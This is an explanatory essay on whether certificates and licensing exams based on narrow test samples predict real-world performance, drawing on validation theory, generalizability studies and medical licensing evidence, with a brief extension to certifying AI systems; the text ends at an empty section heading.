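# Whether certificates based on narrow tests predict performance in varied real work

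## What does a certificate claim, and what does its test observe?

A certificate is an authority's formal statement, issued after a test or other assessment, that a person or system is fit for a stated kind of work. If the law requires a certificate to do the work, it is a licence. Governments license doctors, lawyers, pilots and ships' officers, and professional bodies add voluntary certificates, for instance in the medical specialties. In every case, examiners watch a candidate do a few tasks and then vouch for their ability to do many others.

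Suppose a candidate for her first deck officer's certificate sits written papers on the collision rules, chartwork and ship stability. She then spends an hour in a bridge simulator, where she must take a container ship safely past a vessel crossing from starboard at dusk while two assessors mark her against a checklist. If she passes, international rules allow her to take charge of a navigational watch. She may do so on a bulk carrier or a coaster, in the Dover Strait or in mid-Pacific, in fog, with a crew she has never met, after two weeks of broken sleep.

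The papers and the simulator exercise are the task sample, meaning the tasks that the test contains. The task domain is the whole range of tasks and conditions that people take the certificate to cover. A certificate's scope is any limit it sets on that range, for example to ships below a certain size. Often the scope is very wide. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, point out that a driving licence doesn't forbid a new driver from starting in heavy city traffic, though doing so would be unwise. They add that an American state's licence to practise medicine also has no prescribed limits.

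### From the job to the test

Test developers try to match the sample to the domain with a job analysis (also called a practice analysis), a systematic study of what people in the occupation do. In the most common version, the task inventory, experts list the tasks, and working practitioners report in a survey how often they do each one and how much it matters. For a watchkeeping officer, the list might include fixing the ship's position, giving way to a crossing vessel, calling the master and handing over the watch. The developers then write a blueprint, or test specification, which sets how much of the test goes to each area so that the sample doesn't depend on what the examiners happen to think of.

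A task inventory is quick and broad, but it splits work into separate tasks, and much of the difficulty of professional work lies in judging several things at once. Margolis and colleagues prefer to start from the problems practitioners have to solve and the settings in which they meet them. In medicine, this gives a grid of settings (hospital wards, emergency departments and clinics) against competencies such as medical knowledge and communication. A similar grid for watchkeeping might set open sea, coastal waters and port approaches against lookout, collision avoidance and bridge communication, and an hour in a simulator would cover one or two of its cells.

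Even a good job analysis does not fully determine a test's content, because developers can include only what the format allows. Kane (2009) explains that limited testing time forces a trade-off between breadth and thoroughness, and that developers of licensing tests usually choose breadth, with a few questions on each of many areas. Integrity clearly matters in professional work but can hardly be tested. The job analysis also becomes outdated, and Margolis and colleagues advise repeating it about every seven to ten years.

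A long American lawsuit, *Gulino v. Board of Education*, shows that a certification test's legal standing can depend on how the test was developed. African American and Hispanic teachers in New York challenged a test that their groups passed at less than 80% of the majority's rate. As Margolis and colleagues recount, the court found that the test's makers had not begun with an analysis of teachers' tasks, had tried the questions out on college students, and had set the passing mark without defining minimum competence. A later version tested reading and writing instead of the liberal arts, and an outside organisation carried out an extensive practice analysis for it. This time the court accepted the evidence, against the opinion of its own expert. Margolis and colleagues suggest that the judge may simply have found it obvious that teachers need to read and write. If so, the state won partly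 because it claimed to test only those basic skills.

### Four inferences

A blueprint makes the sample more representative, but it does not show that good performance on the sample predicts performance at sea. Showing that requires an argument, and the most influential account of such arguments comes from Michael Kane, a measurement theorist who for eight years directed research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops the main components of American bar examinations. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) proposed that the evidence one collects about a test should depend on what one wants to conclude from it. The later form of the approach breaks the reasoning into four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Each is an assumption that may be unjustified, as *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on tests that use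 simulation, points out, and strong support for one inference does not make up for a failure in another.

Scoring turns what the officer did into marks. The assessors saw her alter course early and by a wide margin, and they ticked the boxes. Scoring can go wrong when an assessor looks away while the officer checks the radar, or when the two assessors disagree about how many marks to deduct for a hesitation. It can also go wrong when the checklist awards marks for a manoeuvre that experienced masters would avoid. Training the assessors and spreading a candidate's work over several of them both help with the disagreements, but neither fixes a bad checklist. Kane (2012) recommends spreading the work in bar examinations because it averages out the differences that remain after training.

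Generalization is the inference from performance on the tasks tested to performance on other tasks of the same kind. Here it means that the candidate would have done about as well if the assessors had given her a different crossing vessel on a different afternoon. That is false if she happened to have rehearsed this encounter the week before, or if she lost marks only because she had never used that make of simulator. Such luck averages out over a hundred written questions but not over one exercise. Margolis and colleagues warn that when a test contains few tasks, the chance pairing of candidates with tasks can add substantially to the error.

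Extrapolation is the inference from test performance to performance in real work, including kinds of task that the test left out. In the simulator the officer knew that something would happen within the hour, but on a real watch nothing may happen for weeks, and staying alert throughout is part of the job. She also had no tired lookout to manage and no master she might hesitate to wake. Margolis and colleagues consider extrapolation much harder to support than scoring or generalization, for which testing organisations have well-understood procedures. Someone who picks the right answer in an exam may still not do the right thing at work, where the result also depends on colleagues, communication and the surrounding system.

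Making a test more realistic sometimes helps, but it doesn't necessarily make the test more relevant. Margolis and colleagues consider how to test whether a medical student can interpret heart sounds. One option is to use actors as patients and an electronic stethoscope that produces simulated sounds. Another is to attach a recording to a multiple-choice question, which they think would probably measure the skill equally well or better. By the same reasoning, a test in a ship simulator with a realistic sea but only one other ship is weak evidence of how someone would handle heavy traffic.

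Failing a licensing test also supports a firmer conclusion than passing it, because the competence it measures is necessary for good work but not sufficient. If the officer cannot deal with one crossing vessel in a calm simulator, she is unlikely to manage five in fog, but success with one is much weaker evidence that she could manage the five. Kane (2009) makes the same point about lawyers, who put clients at risk if they don't know the law of contracts but need more than that knowledge to be effective.

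The decision to issue or withhold the certificate depends on whether the score reaches a passing mark. That mark may be too high or too low even if every earlier step is sound. Statistics can inform the choice, but, as Kane says, the people responsible for policy have to decide how good is good enough. American states have set different passing marks on the same multiple-choice bar exam. Wherever the mark is set, some incompetent candidates will pass and some competent ones will fail. Retakes make false passes more common, because an unprepared candidate gets another chance at a lucky score.

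Kane imagines two colleagues arguing over a candidate who has passed a test by one point. One worries that he might fail if they repeated the test. The other replies that he passed, has no reason to take it again, and isn't allowed to. The second colleague is right as a matter of fair administration, but the first colleague's doubt still applies when the officer goes to sea.

### Reliability, correlation and validity

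Reliability is the consistency of scores over repeated testing. It is usually expressed as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. If candidates who do well on the morning half of a paper also do well on the afternoon half, the correlation between the halves is high and the paper is reliable in that respect. A reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and Kane says a test with serious consequences should reach at least 0.8, and preferably 0.9. For a licence, it matters at least as much whether the same people would pass a second, similar test, which testers call decision consistency.

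High reliability supports scoring and generalization but not extrapolation. Kane illustrates this with a stopped watch, which is perfectly consistent but right only twice a day.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. The same test can therefore be valid for one interpretation and not for another. For example, the simulator exercise may be good evidence that the officer knows how to apply the collision rules but poor evidence that she will notice a fishing boat at four in the morning.

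Content evidence for a test's validity is mostly expert judgment, backed by a job analysis, that the test's sample represents the domain. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Changing the testing conditions can alter what a test measures. This was a risk when medical boards began to let candidates consult electronic reference works, as doctors do for around 30% of the patients they see. Margolis and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which doctors answered timed questions on clinical cases. Access to the reference did not hurt their performance or change what the test measured. Without a time limit, though, the test might have measured skill at looking things up, and someone with no medical training might have passed.

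The most direct evidence is predictive. Researchers choose a criterion, which is a later performance or outcome, and measure how strongly test scores correlate with it. The strength of that correlation is the test's predictive validity. For a deck officer, the criterion might be collisions and groundings, or the ratings that masters give her. Collisions are rare and have many causes, and ratings depend on who gives them. Any criterion needs its own validity argument, which is one reason Kane gives correlational studies little weight.

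### Do licensing tests forecast anything?

Many testing specialists would say that predictive evidence is irrelevant to a licence. Buckendahl (2023), in *Evaluating Licensure Exams*, told a California licensing board that the purpose of licensure exams is minimum competency to enter practice, "not a predictor of success", and gave the driving test as his example. On this view, the deck officer's certificate records that on a certain day she had the knowledge and skill the authority requires, and is not a prediction about her career.

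Susan Case, then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, explained in The Bar Examiner in 2009 why it is hard to check whether the bar examination predicts success as a lawyer. A university entrance test can be checked against first-year grades, but nobody has a fair and measurable standard of success that fits every kind of lawyer. People who fail never practise, so nobody can know how they would have done. A disappointing result would be hard to interpret, because the problem might be the passing mark and not the examination. And lawyers who know the law still fail their clients through disorganisation, drinking or dishonesty, which the examination was not designed to detect.

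These are good reasons why prediction is hard to check, but weaker reasons for thinking that nobody is predicting. A licence is meant to protect the public from harm that can only happen after the test. Kane, in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, writes that without adequate competence new practitioners "would likely make mistakes that could put their clients at risk". That is a forecast about the people the examination keeps out. Case herself accepts that examiners test a sample of competencies and infer that the scores would hold for a broader set. If the people who fail would have done the work as safely as those who pass, the licence denies them a livelihood without making the public safer. Above the Law's *The Future of the Bar Exam* (2019) says that protecting the public is the only fair reason for limiting the profession to those who pass.

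*Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) argues that candidates for the bar memorise hundreds of rules they will never use, and that some then receive licences without knowing how to interview a client or negotiate with an opponent. Clients assume that a licensed lawyer can do both. The examiners can fairly answer that they never claimed this. The Bar Examiner's *Testing Basics* states that a pass does not show that someone will be competent in all situations, though few clients will have read it.

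The profession's position is less settled than the slogan suggests. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, which Buckendahl co-wrote, describes the gold standard of evidence as showing that people who pass perform competently in practice and people who fail do not. Margolis and colleagues say this is impossible for licences, for the reason Case gives. It is feasible where a certificate is voluntary and uncertified people do the same work, as in many American medical specialties. Among licence holders, researchers can at least compare high scorers with low scorers, although a correlation weakens when everyone in the group has similar scores (range restriction). *The Nevada Bar Exam Study*, by Kwon, Trachok and Faigman, describes an attempt to find out whether higher bar exam scores go with better lawyering. One of the three used to chair Nevada's board of bar examiners.

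So the objection applies to the idea that a licence should identify the best officers or predict how their careers will go. It leaves open a more modest prediction, that people who pass will as a group make fewer dangerous mistakes than the people turned away would have made. Shipowners rely on that prediction when they hire, and so does everyone aboard.

### The same inferences for AI systems

A certificate for an AI system would need the same four inferences. The task sample is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems. During the test, the AI model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Its deployment setting is the combination of users, tools, data, permissions and safeguards in actual use. Scoring turns the model's outputs into marks. Generalization extends the result to similar tasks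 outside the benchmark. Extrapolation extends it from the harness to the deployment setting, where a customer may have connected the model to company email and payment systems that the testers never saw. The decision is whether to certify the system for that use.

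## How many tasks must a test contain before its score says anything about untested ones?

In the simulator, the deck officer met one crossing vessel and kept clear of it. How much her examiners can conclude from this about her handling of the next vessel depends on how closely success at one watchkeeping task correlates with success at others. One exercise would be enough to rank every candidate if all the tasks depended on a single skill and each performance fully reflected it, but if every task required a different skill, even a very long test would not predict performance on the tasks it left out.

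Real work lies somewhere in between, and researchers can measure where using generalizability theory, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972. Earlier test theory split each score into a true part and an error without distinguishing where the error came from. One test could therefore have several reliabilities, depending on whether researchers looked at agreement between assessors, tasks or days. With Cronbach's method, they can estimate these sources of error together, then work out how safely they can generalize to other tasks, assessors and days.

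### Persons, tasks and the match between them

Suppose all the candidates attempt the same exercises and get a mark for each. The marks will differ partly because some candidates are better at the work overall, some exercises are harder, and different exercises suit different candidates. For example, one candidate may read a radar screen quickly but fumble on the radio, while another does the opposite. Statisticians express each kind of spread as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The spread between candidates' overall levels is the person variance, and the spread due to different exercises suiting different candidates is the person-by-task variance.

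The examiners would like to know the average mark that a candidate would get over every task in the domain, but they have only her average over the tasks in the test. The generalizability coefficient shows how well the second stands in for the first:

coefficient = person variance / (person variance + person-by-task variance / number of tasks)

The last term shrinks as the test gets longer, because a candidate's lucky and unlucky matches tend to cancel out. Task difficulty doesn't appear in the formula, since a hard task lowers everyone's mark equally and doesn't change the ranking. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between scores on this test and scores on a second test with the same number of new tasks from the same domain.

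If the person variance is 1 and the person-by-task variance is 4, the coefficient with one task is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. With four tasks it is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. Reaching Kane's minimum of 0.8 would take sixteen simulator exercises. Reaching the 0.9 he prefers would take thirty-six, which is most of a working week at an hour each. The gains shrink as tasks are added, since the first three extra tasks raise the coefficient by 0.30 and the last twenty raise it by only 0.10.

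### Why variety counts for more than length

The sixteen exercises might all be crossing encounters in open water. But officers also differ in which kinds of work suit them, and someone who is good at crossing encounters may be poor in fog or in a narrow channel. Suppose that this person-by-task-type variance is 1 and that the other two variances stay as they were. The new variance shrinks only when the examiners add types, so the formula gains a term:

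coefficient = person variance / (person variance + person-by-type variance / number of types + person-by-task variance / number of tasks)

| Test | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks of one type | 1/(1 + 1 + 4/16) | 0.44 |
| Unlimited tasks of one type | 1/(1 + 1 + 0) | 0.50 |
| 16 tasks spread evenly over 4 types | 1/(1 + 1/4 + 4/16) | 0.67 |
| 16 tasks of 16 types | 1/(1 + 1/16 + 4/16) | 0.76 |
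| 4 tasks of 4 types | 1/(1 + 1/4 + 4/4) | 0.44 |

The coefficient cannot exceed 0.50, however many crossing encounters the examiners add. Five exercises of five different types would reach 0.50, and four exercises of four types do as well as sixteen of one type. Examiners who can add only a few more exercises should choose types of work that the test does not yet cover.

They would not discover the problem from their own results. A candidate's marks on sixteen crossing encounters would agree well with one another, giving a calculated reliability of 2/(2 + 4/16), or 0.89. The calculation cannot separate general watchkeeping skill from skill at crossing encounters, so it counts both as person variance. A narrow test can therefore appear more reliable than a varied one but predict performance across the domain less well.

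In *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, Shavelson (1991) gives an invented example in which five soldiers load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it. Those who are quick at one operation are quick at the others, and the consistency between tasks is 0.99. Testing one operation would therefore be nearly as informative as testing all three for handling that revolver. But the 0.99 doesn't show that the soldiers would rank in the same order at map reading.

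The formula also holds only if examiners draw tasks at random from the domain. They rarely do, because they need tasks that fit the equipment, put nobody in danger and end within the hour. If the simulator cannot produce fog, even a high coefficient doesn't show how well scores generalize to watchkeeping in fog. A blueprint helps only with the areas it lists. Even a perfect coefficient would apply only to a candidate's average performance, so it would set no bound on rare failures.

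### Machinist's mates and Marines

The variances of 1 and 4 are close to those the US Navy found in an engine room. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement project, which Congress had ordered. The US armed forces needed a measure of job performance to check their recruit selection tests against. The project treated each job as a collection of tasks and had service members carry out a sample of them, instead of judging performance with rating forms, as employers commonly do. The National Research Council thinks this choice of benchmark may be unique.

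In the Navy's reliability study, 26 machinist's mates performed 11 tasks in the engine room of a ship similar to their own. They read gauges, operated equipment and dealt with machinery failures. Each task had 12 to 49 steps, and two retired machinist's mates watched every task and marked each step as done or not done. A sailor's score on a task was the proportion of steps done correctly.

The two examiners' total scores had a correlation of about 0.99, but test-takers' relative standing varied much more from task to task. The person-by-task variance was about four times the person variance (25.84 and 6.26, both in thousandths). The reliability coefficient was 0.19 for one task and 0.72 for all eleven. The National Research Council calculated that eighteen tasks would give 0.80, provided that the new ones came from the same domain.

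The Marine Corps ran a larger study with 150 infantrymen at two bases, Camp Lejeune and Camp Pendleton. Its 35 tasks included setting up a helicopter landing zone, installing a field telephone, giving CPR and measuring distances on a map. The person-by-task variance was more than six times the person variance at one base and more than seven times at the other. Even with 35 tasks, the coefficients were only 0.81 and 0.78. Differences between examiners again contributed almost nothing to the error.

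All these coefficients describe how well a test ranks people. When a test has a fixed passing mark, the difficulty of its tasks also matters, because someone who fails a hard set might have passed an easier one. Once the researchers counted differences in difficulty as error, the Navy coefficient fell from 0.72 to 0.65 and the Marine ones fell to 0.76 and 0.72. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors* reports a similar drop for a clinical examination at Heidelberg's medical faculty, in which students move through a series of practical stations. The coefficient was 0.647 for ranking the students and 0.525 for their absolute scores, which also depend on the stations and the examiners.

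Some members of the National Research Council's committee had expected 10 to 15 tasks to be far too few, and were surprised that the military tests did so well. The Council attributes the result to the scoring, since the proportion of steps done correctly gives more information than a single right or wrong answer. It also attributes the examiners' agreement to the checklists, which left little room for opinion, although some observers worried that the examiners were adjusting their marks to match each other's.

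Without such a checklist, the choice of assessor can matter more than the choice of task. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analyses the ratings that clinicians gave to students working with patients. The scores depended mainly on which clinician gave them, and the particular patient made little difference. If one clinician rates the same student with twenty patients, the average still largely reflects that clinician's opinion, so such a test needs more assessors before it needs more tasks.

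### The same pattern in schools

The military figures might reflect something peculiar to military jobs. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compared them with figures from three sets of practical tests for elementary school pupils. In one set, pupils had to find out which paper towel soaked up the most water, what electrical parts were inside closed boxes, and whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry places. Another set covered mathematics, and the third came from a statewide science assessment in California.

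| Test | Person-by-task share of all variance | Coefficient for one task | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California state science | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine infantry | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

In these five cases, a test needed between 8 and 35 tasks before its score became a fairly dependable guide to other tasks of the same kind. The number can't be predicted from the subject alone, since the two science tests needed very different numbers of tasks. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that the state test may have needed fewer because its instructions gave pupils the steps to take, or because its pupils were different. If the instructions were the reason, its scores were more consistent partly because pupils didn't have to plan an investigation.

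Some supporters of practical testing objected that the tasks were not similar enough. The reply was that more similar tasks might no longer represent the variety of the subject. Even similar tasks did not solve the problem. The six closed boxes posed the same puzzle with different contents, yet pupils still varied considerably in which boxes they got right.

Scores in one test format may not predict scores in another, just as with types of task. In the same research, 186 pupils did the electricity and sow bug tasks in four formats: with an observer watching, with a notebook that a marker read later, as a computer simulation, and as short-answer questions. The correlation between scores from two formats averaged only 0.42. The notebooks were a reasonable substitute for the observer, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.71 on the two tasks, but the simulations and short answers were not. Examiners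 who see a deck officer only in a simulator have sampled one format, and they will not learn how much the format affects the score by adding more simulator exercises.

### Case specificity in medicine

Medical researchers ran into the same difficulty when they looked for a general skill of diagnosis. Before the 1970s, many of them assumed that good doctors shared an ability to solve any clinical problem. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka tested this idea by studying how doctors reasoned through cases. Such work showed that experts and novices use much the same strategy, forming hypotheses early and testing them against further findings, but that experts form better hypotheses and form them sooner.

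Having the strategy did not make a doctor consistently accurate. Diagnostic accuracy on one problem correlated with accuracy on another at only about 0.1 to 0.3. To explain this, Elstein proposed that success depends on knowledge of the particular problem. The finding became known as case specificity.

The correlation between single cases is also the reliability coefficient of a one-case test, so it can be used to calculate how many cases an examination needs. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about ten cases if the correlation is 0.3, and thirty-six if it is 0.1. An examination of that length would give a dependable estimate of how candidates would do on more examination cases, but it would not show whether the high scorers' patients fare better.

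Case specificity suggests that an examining board should use as many cases as possible and ask very little about each. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) checked this against three Medical Council of Canada examinations taken by 6,342 graduating students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, followed by questions on the key steps in gathering information, making a diagnosis or managing the patient.

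Cases mattered much less than the name implies. The variance from the match between student and question was 0.1106, more than five times the 0.0195 from the match between student and case. About 80% of the error arose among questions within the same case. For example, a student could recognise the disease and then choose the wrong treatment. Norman and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of testing time, two or three questions per case gave the most reliable scores and one gave the least. The best arrangement had a reliability of 0.58, well below Kane's minimum.

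### How much of the variation is noise?

An officer who does badly in a fog exercise may be weak in fog, or she may have had a lapse that she would not repeat the next day. If every candidate attempts every task only once, no calculation can separate the two, and both are included in the person-by-task variance. Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, raise the possibility that the medical finding is a measurement artifact. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* recounts that Cronbach and three colleagues made a similar objection to the research on school science in 1997, pointing out that an apparent task effect might be partly an effect of the occasion.

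In the earlier school research, Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do two of the science tasks in May and again in October. Lasting differences in which task suited which pupil accounted for 32% of the variance. Another 59% came from changes in that match between May and October, so a pupil might do better with the paper towels in May and with the sow bugs in October. The sample was small, and nearly all the pupils scored high, which left little room for differences in general ability to appear. Some of the change may also reflect real learning over the five months. Still, a study that tested these pupils only in May would have counted both kinds of variation as task specificity.

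Schauber, Hecht and Nouns, in *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation*, show that chance alone could produce the medical pattern. They simulated examinations in which 300 people each answered 100 questions. Each person had a single ability, with no special strengths or weaknesses, and this ability and the question's difficulty determined only the probability of a right answer. On average, differences between people accounted for 2.5% of the variance and differences between questions for 25%. The remaining 72.5% was unexplained, and researchers would probably have interpreted it as case specificity.

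This happens because marking each answer right or wrong hides the probability behind it. A doctor with a three in four chance of answering each question correctly will still get some right and some wrong, and her results will look like a list of things she knows and things she doesn't. The simulation shows that noise alone could produce this pattern, but noise may not be the actual explanation, because real doctors plainly do know more about some diseases than others.

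Comparing scores on repeated tasks with scores on different ones can show how much of a test's error comes from the choice of tasks. According to the National Research Council, scores on the Marine Corps infantry test without live firing correlated at about 0.90 when Marines repeated the test, but at 0.78 across two versions with different tasks. If all the error were random, the two correlations should have been the same. Taken at face value, they put the error at about 10% of the variance with the same tasks and 22% with new ones, so slightly more than half of that 22% came from lasting differences in which tasks each Marine could do well. That share may be too high, since people can remember a task they have done before.

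A short test is no safer when uneven results are due to chance. In the simulation, where only ability and chance affected results, the formula still gives only about 0.78 for a hundred questions. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the officer's bad result in fog was a lapse, almost any further exercises would improve the estimate of her ability, including more crossing encounters. If she is weak in fog, only exercises in fog will show it, and the examiners could then require more training or limit her certificate to clear weather.

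## How well do professional examinations predict later work?

Psychologists who study hiring have compared people's test scores with their later job performance far more often than licensing authorities have. They have found that narrow tests predict performance better than case specificity would suggest. Case specificity is the finding that a doctor's accuracy on one case hardly predicts her accuracy on the next.

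### Validity generalization

For much of the twentieth century, studies found that the same clerical test predicted performance well at one firm and hardly at all at another, so many psychologists concluded that each employer had to check each test for itself. In 1977 the American psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of these differences came from flaws in the studies rather than real differences between firms. One flaw was that many of the studies were small. If a test's true correlation with performance were 0.30 everywhere, and hundreds of firms each checked it on 70 employees, the middle 95% of their results would range from about 0.07 to 0.50 by chance alone.

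Schmidt and Hunter's method, validity generalization, averages the correlations from many studies and estimates how much they would have varied by chance. If little other variation remains, the average should also hold at firms that nobody has studied. The method then corrects the average for range restriction and for errors in measuring performance, both of which lower observed correlations. Supervisors' ratings contain a good deal of error, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, an observed correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.24/0.8, or 0.30. The figure after both corrections is the operational validity, an estimate of how well the test would predict performance among all applicants if employers could measure performance perfectly.

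In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter estimated the operational validity of general cognitive ability at 0.51, among the highest for any hiring method. If they were right, a narrow test can predict performance in varied work without resembling that work. People who learn quickly come to know more about their job and therefore do it better, whether they are clerks or electricians. A professional examination would then be especially useful because it measures that knowledge directly.

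*What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The study found that job knowledge fully accounted for the relation between cognitive ability and job performance. It accounted for only part of the relation between experience and performance, and it didn't explain why conscientious people do better. An examination may therefore pick up much of how cleverness helps a deck officer at work but miss the benefit of being careful.

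The same researchers pooled 87 independent samples of people who had taken job knowledge tests, updating a brief analysis from 1993. The mean operational validity was 0.30 for job performance and 0.35 for performance in training. People with more job knowledge were also slightly less likely to leave (−0.09). Validity for job performance varied across samples, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so if the values follow a bell curve, about four in five lie between 0.12 and 0.48. Job knowledge tests therefore nearly always have some predictive value, but a particular test may predict performance better or worse than the average suggests.

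### What a correlation of 0.30 means

If scores and performance both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line, the share of above-median scorers who are also above the median at work is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.30 gives about 60%, compared with 50% for a useless test and 100% for a perfect one. The table applies this formula to the average correlations that Van Iddekinge and colleagues report.

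| Job knowledge tests | Operational validity | Above-median scorers who are above the median at work |
|---|---|---|
| All tests with a measure of job performance | 0.30 | 60% |
| Written for one particular job | 0.36 | 62% |
| Written for a whole occupation | 0.21 | 57% |
| Used for hiring or promotion | 0.47 | 66% |
| Used for certification | 0.21 | 57% |

Certification tests predict later work poorly. One likely reason is that they have to cover a whole occupation, while an employer can write a test for its own equipment and procedures.

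Licensing authorities also care more about the worst practitioners than about the median. Suppose an examination fails the lowest-scoring tenth of candidates and its correlation with later performance is 0.30. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, about 22% of those who failed would have been among the worst tenth at work, which is more than twice the average risk, but the other 78% would have done better. Among those who passed, about 8.7% would be in the worst tenth, compared with 10% of all candidates. Such an examination may be worth having if a bad practitioner can kill people, but a client can infer very little about an individual practitioner from a pass.

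### Range restriction

All these calculations need a correlation for the full range of candidates, but researchers can observe only the people who passed, whose similar scores weaken it. They can estimate the correlation among all candidates with a standard correction:

corrected correlation = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among those who passed, and *U* is the standard deviation of all candidates' scores divided by the standard deviation of the passers' scores. If *r* is 0.30 and *U* is 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.45 and the bottom is √(1 + 0.09 × 1.25), or about 1.055, so the corrected correlation is about 0.43.

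A ratio of 1.5 requires a demanding examination. The next table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that everyone who passes, and nobody who fails, goes on to practise.

| Candidates who pass | Spread of passers' scores (all candidates = 1) | An observed 0.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 63% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.46 |

*The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) reports the complaint that nearly everyone who takes the American medical licensing examination eventually passes. Where almost everyone passes, the absence of candidates who failed can't explain a weak correlation between exam scores and later performance.

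The formula also assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way below the passing mark, where the evidence is missing, as above it. Suppose knowledge of the collision rules matters a great deal up to the passing mark and not at all beyond it. The examination would then serve its purpose as a licensing test, but scores and performance among licensed officers would have a correlation of 0, and the formula would leave it at 0. A weak correlation among licence holders therefore can't show whether the people turned away would have been dangerous.

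### The dispute over the correction

Researchers who study hiring applied this correction to the wrong studies for decades before anyone noticed. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Researchers need the spread of applicants' scores to calculate *U*, and they have it only in predictive studies, in which an employer tests applicants and measures the performance of those it hires. If the employer used the test to choose whom to hire, the restriction can be large.

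But about 80% of hiring studies are concurrent, which means that researchers test people who already work for the employer. The employer chose these people in some other way, perhaps by interview, so their test scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if the test and the original selection method correlate at 0.50 or less, and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, the spread of test scores falls by no more than 10%. Correcting for this would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 with job performance to at most 0.33. Researchers had nevertheless applied large corrections from the predictive studies to all the others.

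When Sackett and colleagues removed these corrections and added newer data, most estimates fell by 0.10 to 0.20. The estimate for general cognitive ability fell by 0.20, and it was no longer the outstanding predictor. The researchers acknowledge that they had used the faulty method themselves and taught it to their students.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the advice not to correct concurrent studies for range restriction, and describes conditions in which the restriction is substantial. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen, but in their view only when the old selection method correlates above 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that most of the studies were like that. How employers chose their staff years ago remains in dispute,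 and few studies recorded it. Without that information, making no correction will usually underestimate how well a test predicts performance, while borrowing a correction from other studies can greatly overestimate it. The low estimate is safer for someone deciding how much to trust a certificate.

The revision weakens the claim that a general ability test is the best guide to any job, but it is more favourable to tests that contain parts of the job. Structured interviews now rank first, and job knowledge tests and work samples (in which the candidate performs part of the job) are also near the top. Sackett and colleagues conclude that sampling the work usually predicts performance better than measuring a general trait. Combining different methods also recovers most of the lost validity. The average validity across all possible combinations of five common methods fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.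 This suggests that a maritime authority would learn more from written papers, a simulator exercise and a structured interview together than from any one of them.

### Complaints against doctors

The hiring studies mostly use supervisors' opinions to measure performance. Medicine has records of harm, which are a more direct measure of what a licence is supposed to prevent.

*Does Pass/Fail on Medical Licensing Exams Predict Future Physician Performance in Practice?* (Kain, Wiebe and colleagues, 2020) followed 3,404 doctors registered in Alberta who had taken both parts of the Canadian licensing examination between 1992 and 2017. Part I tests medical knowledge and clinical decisions, and Part II tested clinical skills until the Medical Council of Canada stopped offering it in 2021. Doctors had to pass both parts to practise, so the study compared those who passed at the first attempt with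 those who failed before passing. This gives some evidence about doctors who once scored below the passing mark, but none about people who never passed.

Doctors who initially failed Part I had 27% more complaints against them. Those who initially failed Part II prescribed a dangerous mixture of at least two benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and at least two opioids to 30% more patients.

However, many complaints have no merit, and Alberta's medical regulator dismisses between a quarter and half of all complaints. *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024) reports a follow-up that counted only complaints the regulator had not dismissed. Among 539 family doctors, each point lower on Part I was associated with 0.6% higher odds of having at least one such complaint. The paper multiplies this by 100, the number of points in a standard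 deviation, to get 60% higher odds. But the odds compound with each point, so the same figure implies an increase of about 80%.

Neither number is very reliable, because only 38 of the doctors had such a complaint and the researchers used eight variables to predict it. They also accepted results with up to a one in ten probability of arising by chance, instead of the usual one in twenty. The direction of the results agrees with the larger study, but the paper's phrase "compelling evidence" is too strong.

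Part II scores did not predict complaints in either Alberta study, which is odd because many complaints concern how a doctor treats people. But Archer and colleagues cite an earlier Canadian study (Tamblyn and colleagues, 2007) that found a correlation between clinical skills examination scores and later complaints. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a written test predicts complaints better than a practical one.

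### Patients' deaths

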